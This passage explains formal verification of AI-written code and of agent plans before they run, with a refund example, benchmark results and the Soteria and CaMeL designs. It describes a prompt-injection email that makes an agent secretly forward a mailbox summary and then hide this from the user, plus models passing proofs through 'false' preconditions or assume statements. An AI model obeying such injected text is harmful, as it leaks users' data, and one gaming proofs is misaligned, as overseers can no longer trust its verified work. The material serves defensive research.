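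An agent's developer can use the call rule for tools whose code only the supplier has seen. In Verus, the programmer marks such a function with an attribute that makes the verifier use the contract and skip the body. The verifier can still prove that code calling the tool is correct, assuming that the contract describes the tool accurately. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a wrong contract can undermine this guarantee.

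### A function that refunds several order lines

Suppose a customer returns several items from one order, and an AI system writes a function to refund them. The list "lines" contains one amount for each item, numbered from 0:

    refund_lines(order, lines)
      i := 0
      while i < length(lines)
        refund(order, lines[i])
        i := i + 1

The customer paid 120 dollars, the shop has already refunded 30, and the two items cost 50 and 60. Either refund would be fine alone, because 90 dollars are left. The call rule shows what happens when the function makes both:

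| Call | Condition to prove | What follows from the postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| refund(order, 50) | 50 ≤ 120 − 30, that is, 50 ≤ 90: true | refunded = 80 |
| refund(order, 60) | 60 ≤ 120 − 80, that is, 60 ≤ 40: false | nothing, because the proof stops here |

In practice the verifier examines the function for all lists at once, so these numbers do not appear. It marks the call to refund and reports the part of the precondition that it could not prove:

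    lines[i] ≤ total − refunded

One repair is to give refund_lines a precondition on the sum of the amounts:

    precondition:   every entry of lines is positive
                    sum(lines) ≤ total − refunded
    postcondition:  refunded = old(refunded) + sum(lines)

Refunding 50 and 60 is still impossible because they add up to 110, more than the 90 left. A verifier will now report the error in whichever code calls refund_lines with those amounts. A call with 50 and 40 satisfies the precondition.

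The proof still fails, however, because the preservation condition considers an arbitrary round of the loop. In that round, the verifier has no information about the refunded sum except what the invariant provides. The proof needs an invariant that relates the sum to the progress of the loop:

    0 ≤ i ≤ length(lines)
    refunded = old(refunded) + sum(lines[..i])

Here lines[..i] means the first i entries of lines. If the entries are 50 and 40, the refunded sum is 30 before the first round, 80 after it and 120 at the end, and the invariant holds at all three points.

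On entry, i is 0 and the sum of no entries is 0, so the invariant holds. To prove that each round preserves it, the verifier must first show that the precondition of refund holds. By the invariant, the refunded sum plus the next line equals the old sum plus the first i + 1 lines. Since all lines are positive, that is at most the old sum plus all the lines, which the new precondition limits to the total. Refunding the next line therefore keeps the refunded sum within the total. The postcondition of refund then guarantees that the refunded sum has grown by this line, so the invariant holds again with i + 1 in place of i. On exit, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant implies the postcondition. The loop terminates because length(lines) − i falls by one each round.

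An automatic solver may need help with one step in this argument, which is that the first few numbers in a list of positive numbers never add up to more than the whole list. This is obvious to people, but the proof uses induction on the length of the list, which solvers often do not find. The author can supply the step as a lemma, a separate statement with its own proof.

A useful invariant must be true before every round and strong enough to imply that it will still be true one round later. The simpler invariant refunded ≤ total is true before every round but too weak for the proof. It allows a state in which the first line is done, the refunded sum is already 120 and a line of 40 is still to come. The call to refund would fail in that state. No run of the function reaches it, but the invariant does not rule it out.

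A real refund tool can also fail and leave the record unchanged. The equality in the invariant then has to become "at most", because some earlier refunds may not have happened. The proof that each call stays within the limit still works, but the postcondition can guarantee only that the refunded sum has risen by no more than the sum of the lines.

### From annotated code to a verdict

A verifier carries out such a proof in several stages. The author supplies the program with its contracts, invariants and any lemmas. One component translates this annotated code into a simpler intermediate language, which for Dafny is Boogie. A second generates verification conditions from the translation, usually at least one for every call, loop and postcondition. A third passes these conditions to an SMT solver such as Microsoft's Z3.

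For the second refund in the example, the verification condition looks like this:

    total = 120 and refunded0 = 30 and refunded1 = refunded0 + 50
      ⇒  60 ≤ total − refunded1

The program's variable "refunded" has become two variables because a variable in a logical formula cannot change value. Gladshtein and Leino's generator introduces a new name each time the program changes a variable. It works forwards along each path, collecting what is true so far, whereas Dijkstra's calculation works backwards. Gladshtein and Leino note that this produces more conditions but makes the solver's performance more stable.

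The solver looks for values that make the condition false. It combines a search over which parts of the formula are true with special procedures for arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. Here it quickly finds a counterexample, refunded1 = 80. If it can instead show that none exists, the condition is proved for all values. The verifier accepts the program when all conditions are proved, and Dafny does not compile a program until then.

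The solver may also run out of time or memory, which leaves the condition neither proved nor disproved. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) list the possible reasons for a failed or timed-out condition: the statement is false, an invariant is too weak, a needed fact is missing, or the solver has too many facts to search. In one graph algorithm, 36 conditions timed out although the algorithm was correct. The solver proved all of them after the AI system hid most definitions from the main function and moved the reasoning into small lemmas.

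### Automatic verifiers and proof assistants

In automatic verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, the author writes the invariants and some hints, and a solver finds the rest of the proof. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the author writes the proof itself, giving some steps explicitly and using commands that search for routine arguments to produce others. The assistant's kernel, a small checker, confirms that every step of the complete proof follows from the rules of logic. For refund_lines, a Dafny author might write the invariant and one lemma. A Lean author would also have to show how the limit on the next refund follows from them, even if that only meant naming the right command.

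*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between Dafny and Lean as one between automation and trust. A Dafny proof is only as reliable as the SMT solver, a very large program in which researchers have repeatedly found bugs, whereas a small kernel checks Lean proofs. A proof assistant also lets the user write the missing steps by hand when a solver gets stuck.

The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of work to write. A post on the Dafny blog gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler that its developers proved correct in Coq, whose proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. AI systems can take over much of this work, but the models that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded far more often in Dafny than in Lean.

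### Letting an AI system write the proof

A proof's validity does not depend on how reliable its author is. If an AI system proposes a false invariant for refund_lines, the entry or preservation condition fails and the verifier rejects the program. If it cites a lemma that does not exist, which Zhao and colleagues often saw in Lean, the checker rejects the proof. These mistakes take time to fix, but they do not make the verifier or checker accept a faulty function.

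This makes guessing a reasonable strategy. The Dafny post describes a tool, dafny-annotator, that asks a language model for five possible annotations. It tries each one at every permitted place in the program, so the model doesn't have to specify its location, and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. In one example, a function finds the integer square root of N by counting r upwards until the square of r + 1 exceeds N. The code is correct, but Dafny cannot prove it until somebody adds the invariant that the square of r is at most N.

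The usual method is a loop in which the model generates code, invariants and a proof, the verifier checks them, and the model uses the error messages to repair what failed. Zhao and colleagues gave models up to 15 rounds of repair on textbook algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, nearly tripled its pass rate in Dafny over those rounds. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stopped improving after the first few, and using the same amount of computation for fresh attempts worked at least as well as repair.

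Repair is safe only if the model cannot change what it has to prove. The precondition on the sum was a sensible change to the contract of refund_lines, but the model could also have made the proof pass by adding the precondition "false". No call satisfies that precondition, so any function body would meet the contract. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) therefore freezes the contract before the model writes any code. If the frozen contract allowed any list of amounts, the model would have to repair the body instead, for example by adding up the lines first and refunding nothing if the sum is too large.

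Wesselink and colleagues used the same principle when Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote and proved Dafny versions of 37 published algorithms. A person approved each contract, and a tool then locked the contract and every definition it mentions, because weakening a definition weakens the contract without changing its text. Other tools rejected axioms and "assume" statements, which make a verifier accept a claim without proof. The ban was needed because a Verus program that assumes "false" can prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and some of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested resorted to such statements.

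Their loop also tests invariants before anyone tries to prove them. A checker runs a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs and looks for states in which the invariant is false. It then alters some of the states, keeps those that still satisfy the invariant, and runs the next piece of code from them. For refund_lines with the invariant refunded ≤ total, it might change the refunded sum from 80 to 120. A further refund of 40 would bring the sum to 160, above the total, which shows that the invariant is too weak. These tests can't prove that an invariant holds, but they save effort on hopeless proofs. For seven proof conditions, every attempt to make them easier for the solver failed, and the checker showed that all seven were false.

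### What no verifier can do

No amount of engineering will produce a verifier that gives the right answer for every program. To see why, take any program p that has nothing to do with refunds and write this function:

    run p
    record a refund of one dollar more than the customer paid

The function exceeds the refund limit if p finishes and stays within it if p runs forever. A perfect verifier could therefore determine, for every p, whether p ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953, proving that no program can decide in all cases whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

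A sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a program that breaks its contract, must leave some correct programs unproved. If it eventually accepted every correct program, anybody could find out whether p finishes by running p while also running the verifier on the function above. Either p would finish, or the verifier would accept the function, which would show that p never finishes. That would again solve the halting problem. Supplying invariants removes the loops from the problem, but a proof can still fail because no solver can decide all formulas that combine multiplication of whole numbers with "for all" and "there exists". A solver can decide all formulas that only add and compare whole numbers, such as the one for the second refund.

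Some techniques always give an answer because they prove less. A type system checks simple conditions on every part of a program, usually without invariants. Astrauskas, Müller and colleagues write in *Leveraging Rust Types for Modular Specification and Verification* that Rust's type system guarantees memory safety, which excludes errors such as using memory that the program has already released, but that anything beyond this requires program verification. The limit on refunds therefore requires program verification. Bounded model checking follows a loop for a fixed number of rounds and uses a solver to check whether any input leads to a violation within them. It needs no invariant, and with a bound of two rounds it would find the failure with 50 and 60. If it finds no violation, longer lists remain unchecked unless something else limits their length.

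The theorems of Turing and Rice concern all programs, and they do not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program, such as refund_lines, meets its conditions. Nor does anyone have to verify arbitrary code. Dijkstra observed that a programmer can always change a program so that its termination becomes decidable. For instance, a counter that stops a loop after 1,000 rounds makes the loop's termination obvious, though the programmer must then specify what happens to any unfinished work.

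An AI system can rewrite a function quickly, so it can try several versions to find one that can be proved. Yu and Martins had a model write four versions of each of 73 small functions, using either arrays or lists and either loops or recursion. In one task, the two array versions passed at once and the two list versions needed two rounds of repair. The best single style led to proofs for 44 functions, and at least one of the four styles did for 49. Whoever runs the verifier can refuse all code without a proof. This keeps functions that break their contracts out of service, but it also rejects some correct functions, because no verifier can prove every correct function. The AI system has to write those differently, or a person has to review them.

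## How much AI-written and existing code has been proved

Refusing all code without a proof is practical only if AI systems can supply proofs often enough. Researchers call turning a contract into code and a proof "vericoding". In 2025, language models could vericode most simple functions in Dafny but only a minority in Lean. By October 2026, they had proved every solution in a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems, and companies had begun to apply the models to widely used software.

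### From a finished contract to a proof

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 contracts and asked language models for code that provably meets them. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. They did better when the code already existed and lacked only invariants and similar annotations. On 782 such programs in Dafny, the best model succeeded on 89%, and at least one model succeeded on 97%. For another 157 tasks, adding a plain-language description to the contract did not help. At least one model solved 87% of these tasks in Dafny with or without the description, and in Verus the figure fell from 47% to 38% when it was added.

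Zhao and colleagues consider the overall rates inflated because many of the tasks were basic. The rates also do not allow a fair comparison of the three languages, since each language had different tasks. They therefore wrote equivalent contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean for 77 textbook algorithms. Some of these maintain a search tree that rebalances itself after every change. To prove one of them correct, a model needs an invariant about the whole tree, not only the part that a single step alters.

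| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, several models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 43% | 12% | 12% |

The lower two rows include only solutions that also passed a second test, in which a language model judged whether the code implemented the requested algorithm. Dafny accepted Gemini's solutions to 56% of the problems, but more than a quarter of those solutions failed the second test. Some used statements that bypass the proof. Others implemented a simpler algorithm, such as one without a shortcut that speeds up later searches. A slower algorithm can still meet its contract, so for a safety condition that does not mention speed, the relevant success rate is between 40% and 56%.

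*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming practice and competitions. Each problem has a plain-language description, an expert-reviewed Verus contract, a correct solution in Rust and a proof. In one test, a model receives the contract and the solution and has to write the proof. The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote the proof on its first attempt for 13.8% of the problems. On a sample of 200 problems, its success rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten.

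Five months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, reported proofs for all 1,007 problems that the benchmark then contained. They used Rust-Prover, a tool of their own, which works in four steps:

1. A translation program, or an AI agent where that program fails, restates the Verus contract in the tool's own format.
2. The tool translates the Rust code and the contract into Lean. An arithmetic overflow that would halt the Rust program becomes an explicit failure in Lean.
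3. The tool turns each contract into a theorem, which states that the function returns a result for every input the precondition allows. A false postcondition would produce an error instead of a result, so the theorem implies the postcondition. Some contracts became several theorems, which made 1,325 in all.
4. An agent writes the proof. It may submit up to 40 versions within three hours, but it may not change the code or the theorem, and Lean must report no axioms beyond its three standard ones.

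One problem is to write a function that reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result does not fit into 32 bits. The solution repeatedly moves the last digit of the remaining number to the end of the result. For 123, the pair of remaining number and result goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The agent's proof used the invariant that continuing from the current pair leads to the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, needed about two minutes and three submissions for this proof, which added about 150 lines of Lean. It had never seen the benchmark's own proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

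Lean's kernel checked all 1,325 proofs, but it could not check the first two steps. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched that of the Rust original. Tests also confirmed 658 of the restated contracts. Agents reviewed most of the others and found none wrong or weaker than the original.

The jump from 14% to 100% overstates the progress in a few months, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no tools, while the agents could use Lean's error messages, worked examples and other accepted proofs. To separate these effects, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Such exposure cannot explain the Lean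 results, because nobody had written Lean proofs of these theorems before.

The choice of problems also favoured success. Xie and colleagues left out tasks that need fractional numbers or complex data structures. They discarded another 354 problems for which an agent and a human expert could not complete a proof within a set time, usually 20 minutes each, so the benchmark contains only problems that had already been proved.

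### From plain language to a proved program

Developers usually start from a description, not a contract. Xie and colleagues tested this case too, by giving the models only the plain-language problem and asking for the contract, the code and the proof. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models:

| Task | What the model received | Success at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Write the code | Description | 97.5% |
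| Write the contract | Description | 57.2% |
| Write the proof | Correct contract and code | 13.8% |
| Write all three | Description | 6.8% |

The last rate is so low mainly because all three parts must be right for the same problem. If success at each part were independent of the others, the expected rate would be the product of the first three rates, 7.7%, which is close to the measured 6.8%. A model that writes excellent code still fails at the full task more than nine times out of ten, and proofs were the largest obstacle.

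The results of Serbanuta and colleagues largely remove that obstacle. With a proof rate of 100%, the same multiplication gives about 56%, and almost all of the remaining failures come from the contracts. This is a rough estimate, because it combines GPT-5.5's contracts with the proofs of a newer model that had many attempts. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reach a similar conclusion from their work at a verification company, which is that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the conditions and choosing the assumptions.

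Contracts are harder to write than code partly because they must be neither too weak nor too strong. Xie and colleagues accepted a precondition only if it met both requirements. For most postconditions, they tested whether the condition accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones. A typical problem had about 2,600 wrong results to test against.

Tests and reviewers found faults in 132 of the benchmark's own 1,006 contracts, or 13%. An AI agent had written most of the contracts, with instructions to accept every correct solution and no others. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The first version of its postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

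Another likely reason, Xie and colleagues suggest, is that training data contains vast numbers of programs but few formal contracts. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 wrote correct code for 82.5% of the problems but a correct contract for only 0.4%. Models also had difficulty reading contracts. GPT-5.5's success rate at writing code fell from 97.5% to 77.4% when it was given the contract instead of the description.

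Contest problems are a favourable case because they specify the required result exactly. A company's refund policy is usually vaguer, so a model that turns it into a contract has to decide what the text leaves open.

### Crash-freedom in 123 libraries

Most existing software has no contract, and it may run to many thousands of lines in a language not designed for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, that proved one simple property for all the programs to avoid writing a separate contract for each.

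The project started from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source libraries with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library. If the program crashes, the tester has found a bug. Anthropic and Theorem converted such tests into formal statements automatically, and Claude then had to prove that no input could make the program crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The property can be written as a contract:

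    test_program(input)
      precondition:
        the input is smaller than 64 MB
        the program runs in a single thread
        the processor and operating system behave
          like the models of RISC-V and Linux
      postcondition:
        the program exits normally, with no crash,
        memory error or failed assertion

The precondition on size excludes few realistic inputs. The number of inputs it allows has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them. The postcondition also covers assertions, which are conditions that the libraries' programmers wrote into the code. The proof shows that every assertion the test program can reach holds.

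The proofs concern compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, counts this as the project's main advantage, because nobody has to rewrite old software in a language made for verification. It also means that a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. But the proof applies only to the compiled program it was written for. RISC-V is one family of processors, and the same source code compiles to different instructions for a phone or server that uses another.

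OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, written for the Rocq proof assistant. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody needs to read these proofs, because Rocq's kernel checks every step. To learn what Claude has proved, a person needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, including the model of the machine.

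While working on the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that earlier tests had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. If Claude had to fix a library to complete a proof, the proof applies only to the fixed version and doesn't protect users who still run the old one.

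Crash-freedom is a weak postcondition. A library that misreads every number in a file still exits normally, as would a refund tool that pays the wrong customer. The project therefore included two stronger results. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard. Conformance is much closer to a full contract, because the standard determines what the code must produce.

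The second concerned an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a subset of Python. The AI system wrote it in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The description itself might be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET attributes the roughly 850 differences to known edge cases.

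Python has no precise written definition, and *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that in practice the language means whatever CPython does. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agent therefore had to test each copy against CPython itself, on tens of thousands of inputs, before proving theorems about it. A second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython.

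One of these functions calculates how many numbers lie between two limits at a given step. The original contains an assertion that the step is not zero, and every proof about the copy takes this as a precondition.

Andrews and Zhang's work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. But it gives a weaker guarantee than the proofs about compiled libraries, because the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests check that the copies match the C code that people run.

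### Signal's encryption in compiled code

A proof that a messaging program is secure needs conditions on what an attacker can learn or forge, because a program that never crashes may still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to the encrypted messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents verified Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions".

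Earlier proofs about encrypted messaging often concerned the protocol, the abstract rules for exchanging keys and messages. A program can implement a sound protocol incorrectly, for example by using the wrong key in one rare case. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the project addresses this kind of coding error.

The agents verified a small test program, not the whole app. The program uses Signal's library to set up a session between two people and exchange messages. The proof does not cover the rest of the library, so it gives no guarantee for group chats. It also assumes that an attacker cannot break the ciphers. Proofs about encrypted messaging normally need this assumption, because nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable. If someone found a fast way to break one of them, the theorem would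 remain true, but its assumption would be false and the messages would no longer be secret.

Google's AI took four weeks to prove an implementation of Signal, according to the Japanese news report *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Kohli and Chaudhuri report that the proof is more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes reports about 6.5 million, perhaps because they count different parts. Either figure is far more than a team of people could write in a month.

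Anthropic and Theorem could use one postcondition for all 239 test programs, but Signal needed its own conditions. More computing power speeds up the proof, but someone still has to decide which protections matter, what an attacker can do and how to state both formally. The same conditions apply to every message between two people, so the work of getting them right stays useful for many years.

### Time and cost for an agent's code

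Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make formal verification cheap enough for developers to use on much more software. He also expected verification to become more necessary, because he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. The forecast about cost has held up well. For comparison, Anthropic notes that an earlier proof, of the small operating-system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years.

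In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI systems translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from Rocq into Lean and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on this, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years to do it by hand. Most of the saving depends on the kind of task. Every correct translation must preserve meaning, so Theorem could define correctness once for all 1,276 statements. A company whose functions do different things has to define correctness for each one.

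For single functions, the most detailed figures come from Serbanuta and colleagues. Opus 5.5 took a median of 3.4 minutes per proof, at a median cost of 1.20 dollars, and the slowest proof took 70 minutes. The whole benchmark cost 1,792 dollars and took 35 hours with three agents working in parallel. In a second run, a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried every theorem first, and Opus tried those Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and the recorded cost fell to 643 dollars, though the costs of some sessions were not recorded.

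Small models have also improved quickly. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in all 43 of its attempts at ten of the theorems. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort or higher, for about 50 cents each. Ten theorems are a small sample, but Haiku 5.5 later proved the ten most expensive theorems of the second run at each of its two highest effort settings.

These prices are low enough to make it practical to prove the body of a tool that an AI system writes. The function refund_lines has a single loop and is no more complicated than many of the contest problems. If its proof takes a few minutes and costs a dollar or two, the shop pays only once, however many times it runs the function. When the refund policy changes, an AI system can write a new proof for about the same price.

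A person can leave the proof to the verifier, and in principle the code too, but must still read the contract. In the benchmark of Xie and colleagues, the median solution has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of contract and 94 lines of proof. Expert review took them about seven minutes per problem, roughly twice the median time Opus 5.5 later took to write a proof. A hurried reviewer may miss that a contract has no meaningful postcondition, which makes the proof useless.

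Developers are also starting to apply these methods to the software that runs agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed corrections, some for errors that depend on the timing of parallel steps. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but note that it does not yet show the code is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and the conditions that someone has written down.

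Proofs are harder to justify for an agent that writes a plan while a customer waits. Four weeks of computation can be worthwhile for the libraries and Signal's test program because the code is fixed and its conditions are stable, but a plan may exist for only a few seconds and run once. At the median figures above, a shop that handled 1,000 customers a day with a new plan for each would spend about 1,200 dollars a day on proofs, and every customer would wait more than three minutes. In the comparison on ten theorems, Haiku 5.5 cost less than half as much as Opus but was slower, taking 7 to 12 minutes per proof compared with 4 to 8.

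However, an agent's plan can be much easier to prove than a contest solution. It consists mostly of calls to tools that already have contracts, and if it has no loops, the proof needs no loop invariants. An SMT solver can then often decide the verification conditions without help from a language model.

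## Checking an agent's plan before it runs

If an agent writes its whole plan in advance, a verifier can examine every call that the plan allows before any of them takes effect. In Meijer's "generate, verify, then execute", a model writes the plan in a restricted language with little more than tool calls, branches and simple loops. Only a plan that meets the tools' contracts and the company's policies goes to the program that runs the tools.

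### From proof-carrying code to plans

The idea predates language models. In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code, in which, as Ciliberto and colleagues summarize it, a program comes with a proof of safety that the recipient checks before running it. The recipient does not have to trust whoever wrote the program or the proof. This is practical because checking a proof is usually quick, even though finding one may take a long search.

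Java and .NET, two widely used software platforms, have long checked programs in a similar way. Programs for them are usually distributed as bytecode, a compact set of instructions. Before running the bytecode, the platform verifies that it handles memory and types correctly and respects access rights. Meijer presents plan verification as an extension of this step. He also points out that bytecode verification leaves some checks until the program runs, such as whether each array index is in range.

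A verifier can check a plan before it runs only if the plan is data that the verifier can read. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), an account of a talk by Meijer, gives a small example in Lean. In it, a plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The rules for proving "this plan deletes nothing" cover finishing and reading but not removing, so no plan that deletes a file can have a proof. If a plan reads a file, the proof must cover every possible content of the file, because the rest of the plan may depend on it. The proof guarantees only that the plan itself deletes nothing. The plan could still read a confidential file, and the program that runs the plan could still delete files.

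### Why an email cannot add a call

Meijer's main example is an assistant with one tool that fetches mail and another that sends it. A user asks for a summary of her emails. One email claims that, for legal compliance, the assistant must send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without telling her. An agent that chooses its tool calls one at a time reads this email and may treat it as an instruction. In the example, it sends the summary to the attacker, then shows the user a harmless-looking list.

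In Meijer's design, the model writes the plan before anyone fetches the mail. Without its JSON notation, the plan is:

    emails  = fetch_mail()
    summary = summarize_emails(emails)
    return summary

The malicious message arrives when the first line runs. By then the list of calls is complete, and the program that runs the plan treats the message as a value to pass on. The second line calls a language model, and the message may manipulate its output, but that model only returns text. The attacker can corrupt the summary but cannot add a call to send_email.

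An attacker can instead hide an instruction in a tool's description, as in the earlier data flow example, so that the plan sends the summary outside from the start. Meijer's ban on sending mail out of the company catches such a plan. He writes it as a source-to-sink rule, which means the verifier checks whether data could travel from the source (fetched mail) to the sink (the body of an email to an outside address). Existing code security scanners, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, can do this check, but they find only the kind of leak that the rule describes. If the assistant could also invite outsiders to meetings, a plan could put the summary into an invitation without breaking this rule.

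Choosing an agent's calls in advance doesn't determine their arguments. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put their own account number on the invoice, the agent makes exactly the calls the user wanted but pays the attacker. The verifier therefore also has to track where arguments come from.

CaMeL, a defence that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, tracks where data comes from while the plan runs. It has one model write the plan and a second model, without tools, read untrusted text. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) perform as many of CaMeL's checks as possible before the plan runs. In one of their examples, the plan reads messages in a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. The verifier rejects this plan because recipients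 must be trusted, and the address comes from text that anyone in the channel could have written.

Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for tools with side effects using the plan alone. The other six depend on facts that are available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file, so they need runtime checks, as array indexes do in Java.

Checking the plan early also saves work, for the policies such a check can handle. Suppose a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after a specialist approves. If the plan leaves out the approval, a check of the plan finds the mistake before the agent starts work, while a runtime check finds it only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation.

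### How Soteria verifies a plan

Meijer wrote in 2025 that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's usefulness. He and colleagues have since tested a complete system, Soteria. During setup, a language model first translates a company's policy and tool descriptions into formal conditions. People then check the result against the policy, clause by clause.

Some of these conditions are ordinary tool contracts. The others are policies, which He and colleagues write as first-order formulas over the trace, meaning statements about calls that use "for every" and "there exists". One airline rule is that nobody may cancel a reservation if the customer has already flown part of it. The airline's agent has a tool, No-Flown, that returns "true" if none of the flights has taken place. The rule then becomes:

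    for every call c to Cancel-Resv
      there exists a call d to No-Flown such that
        d comes before c,
        d and c concern the same reservation, and
        d returned true

The plan is a guarded transition system. This is a graph whose nodes are states, or stages of the procedure, and whose arrows are transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold for the plan to take that route. He and colleagues give this plan for the request "Cancel reservation RES123", assuming a policy that also limits cancellation to 24 hours after booking:

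    LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Resv(rid)               → CHECK_AGE
    CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)    → CHECK_RULES
    CHECK_RULES:  if hrs ≤ 24                        → DO_CANCEL
                  otherwise                          → NOT_PERMITTED
    DO_CANCEL:    res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)     → DONE

The verifier goes through the graph from the start and computes a symbolic state for each node, which is a formula describing all the values the plan's variables could have there. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, as in the call rule, and a guard adds its own condition. At CHECK_RULES, the formula consists of the postconditions of Get-Resv and Hours-Diff, and at DO_CANCEL it also contains hrs ≤ 24. If two routes lead to the same node, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

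Soteria then uses Dafny to check the plan for three properties:

- **Preconditions.** At every tool call, the symbolic state and the guard must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** Some values must satisfy the formula at each node, since otherwise the plan could never get there. At every branch, at least one guard must be true. The plan above meets this requirement, but if its guards were hrs < 24 and hrs > 24, it would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.
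- **Policy.** Every route through the plan must satisfy every policy formula.

The policy check uses the step counter, call logs and map of origins that Soteria keeps as ghost state. "There exists a call to No-Flown" becomes "the log of No-Flown has an entry", and "comes before" becomes a comparison of step numbers. The verifier must prove the resulting formula at every node where the plan can end.

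The cancellation plan fails this check. On the route to DONE, the log of Cancel-Resv has one entry and the log of No-Flown is empty, so the required earlier call is missing. Dafny reports the failed condition, and Soteria sends the broken rule to the planning model. To repair the plan, the model must add a call to No-Flown before the cancellation and a guard that allows the cancellation only if the call returned "true". The guard is needed because the formula requires "true" and the tool may return "false".

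Because the verifier checks the whole plan, it can also require that an action be followed by another one later. In some of the tests, the agent had to read back every file it wrote, and Soteria rejects a plan if any successful path through it omits this step.

The planning model gets up to eight more attempts to repair a faulty plan. If they all fail, Soteria uses the plan that came closest to passing. A second language-model agent then carries out the plan, which it receives as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. Because this agent may make calls that are not in the plan, a monitor checks every proposed call against the contracts and policies, using the actual trace, and blocks any call that would break one. The monitor also checks the tool's postcondition after each call. If the postcondition is false, Soteria stops the run, because the proof relied on a contract that has turned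 out to be wrong.

There is also a strict mode, which allows only the calls the plan provides for next. If the user asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though the lookup is harmless and breaks no rule.

### What Soteria achieved in tests

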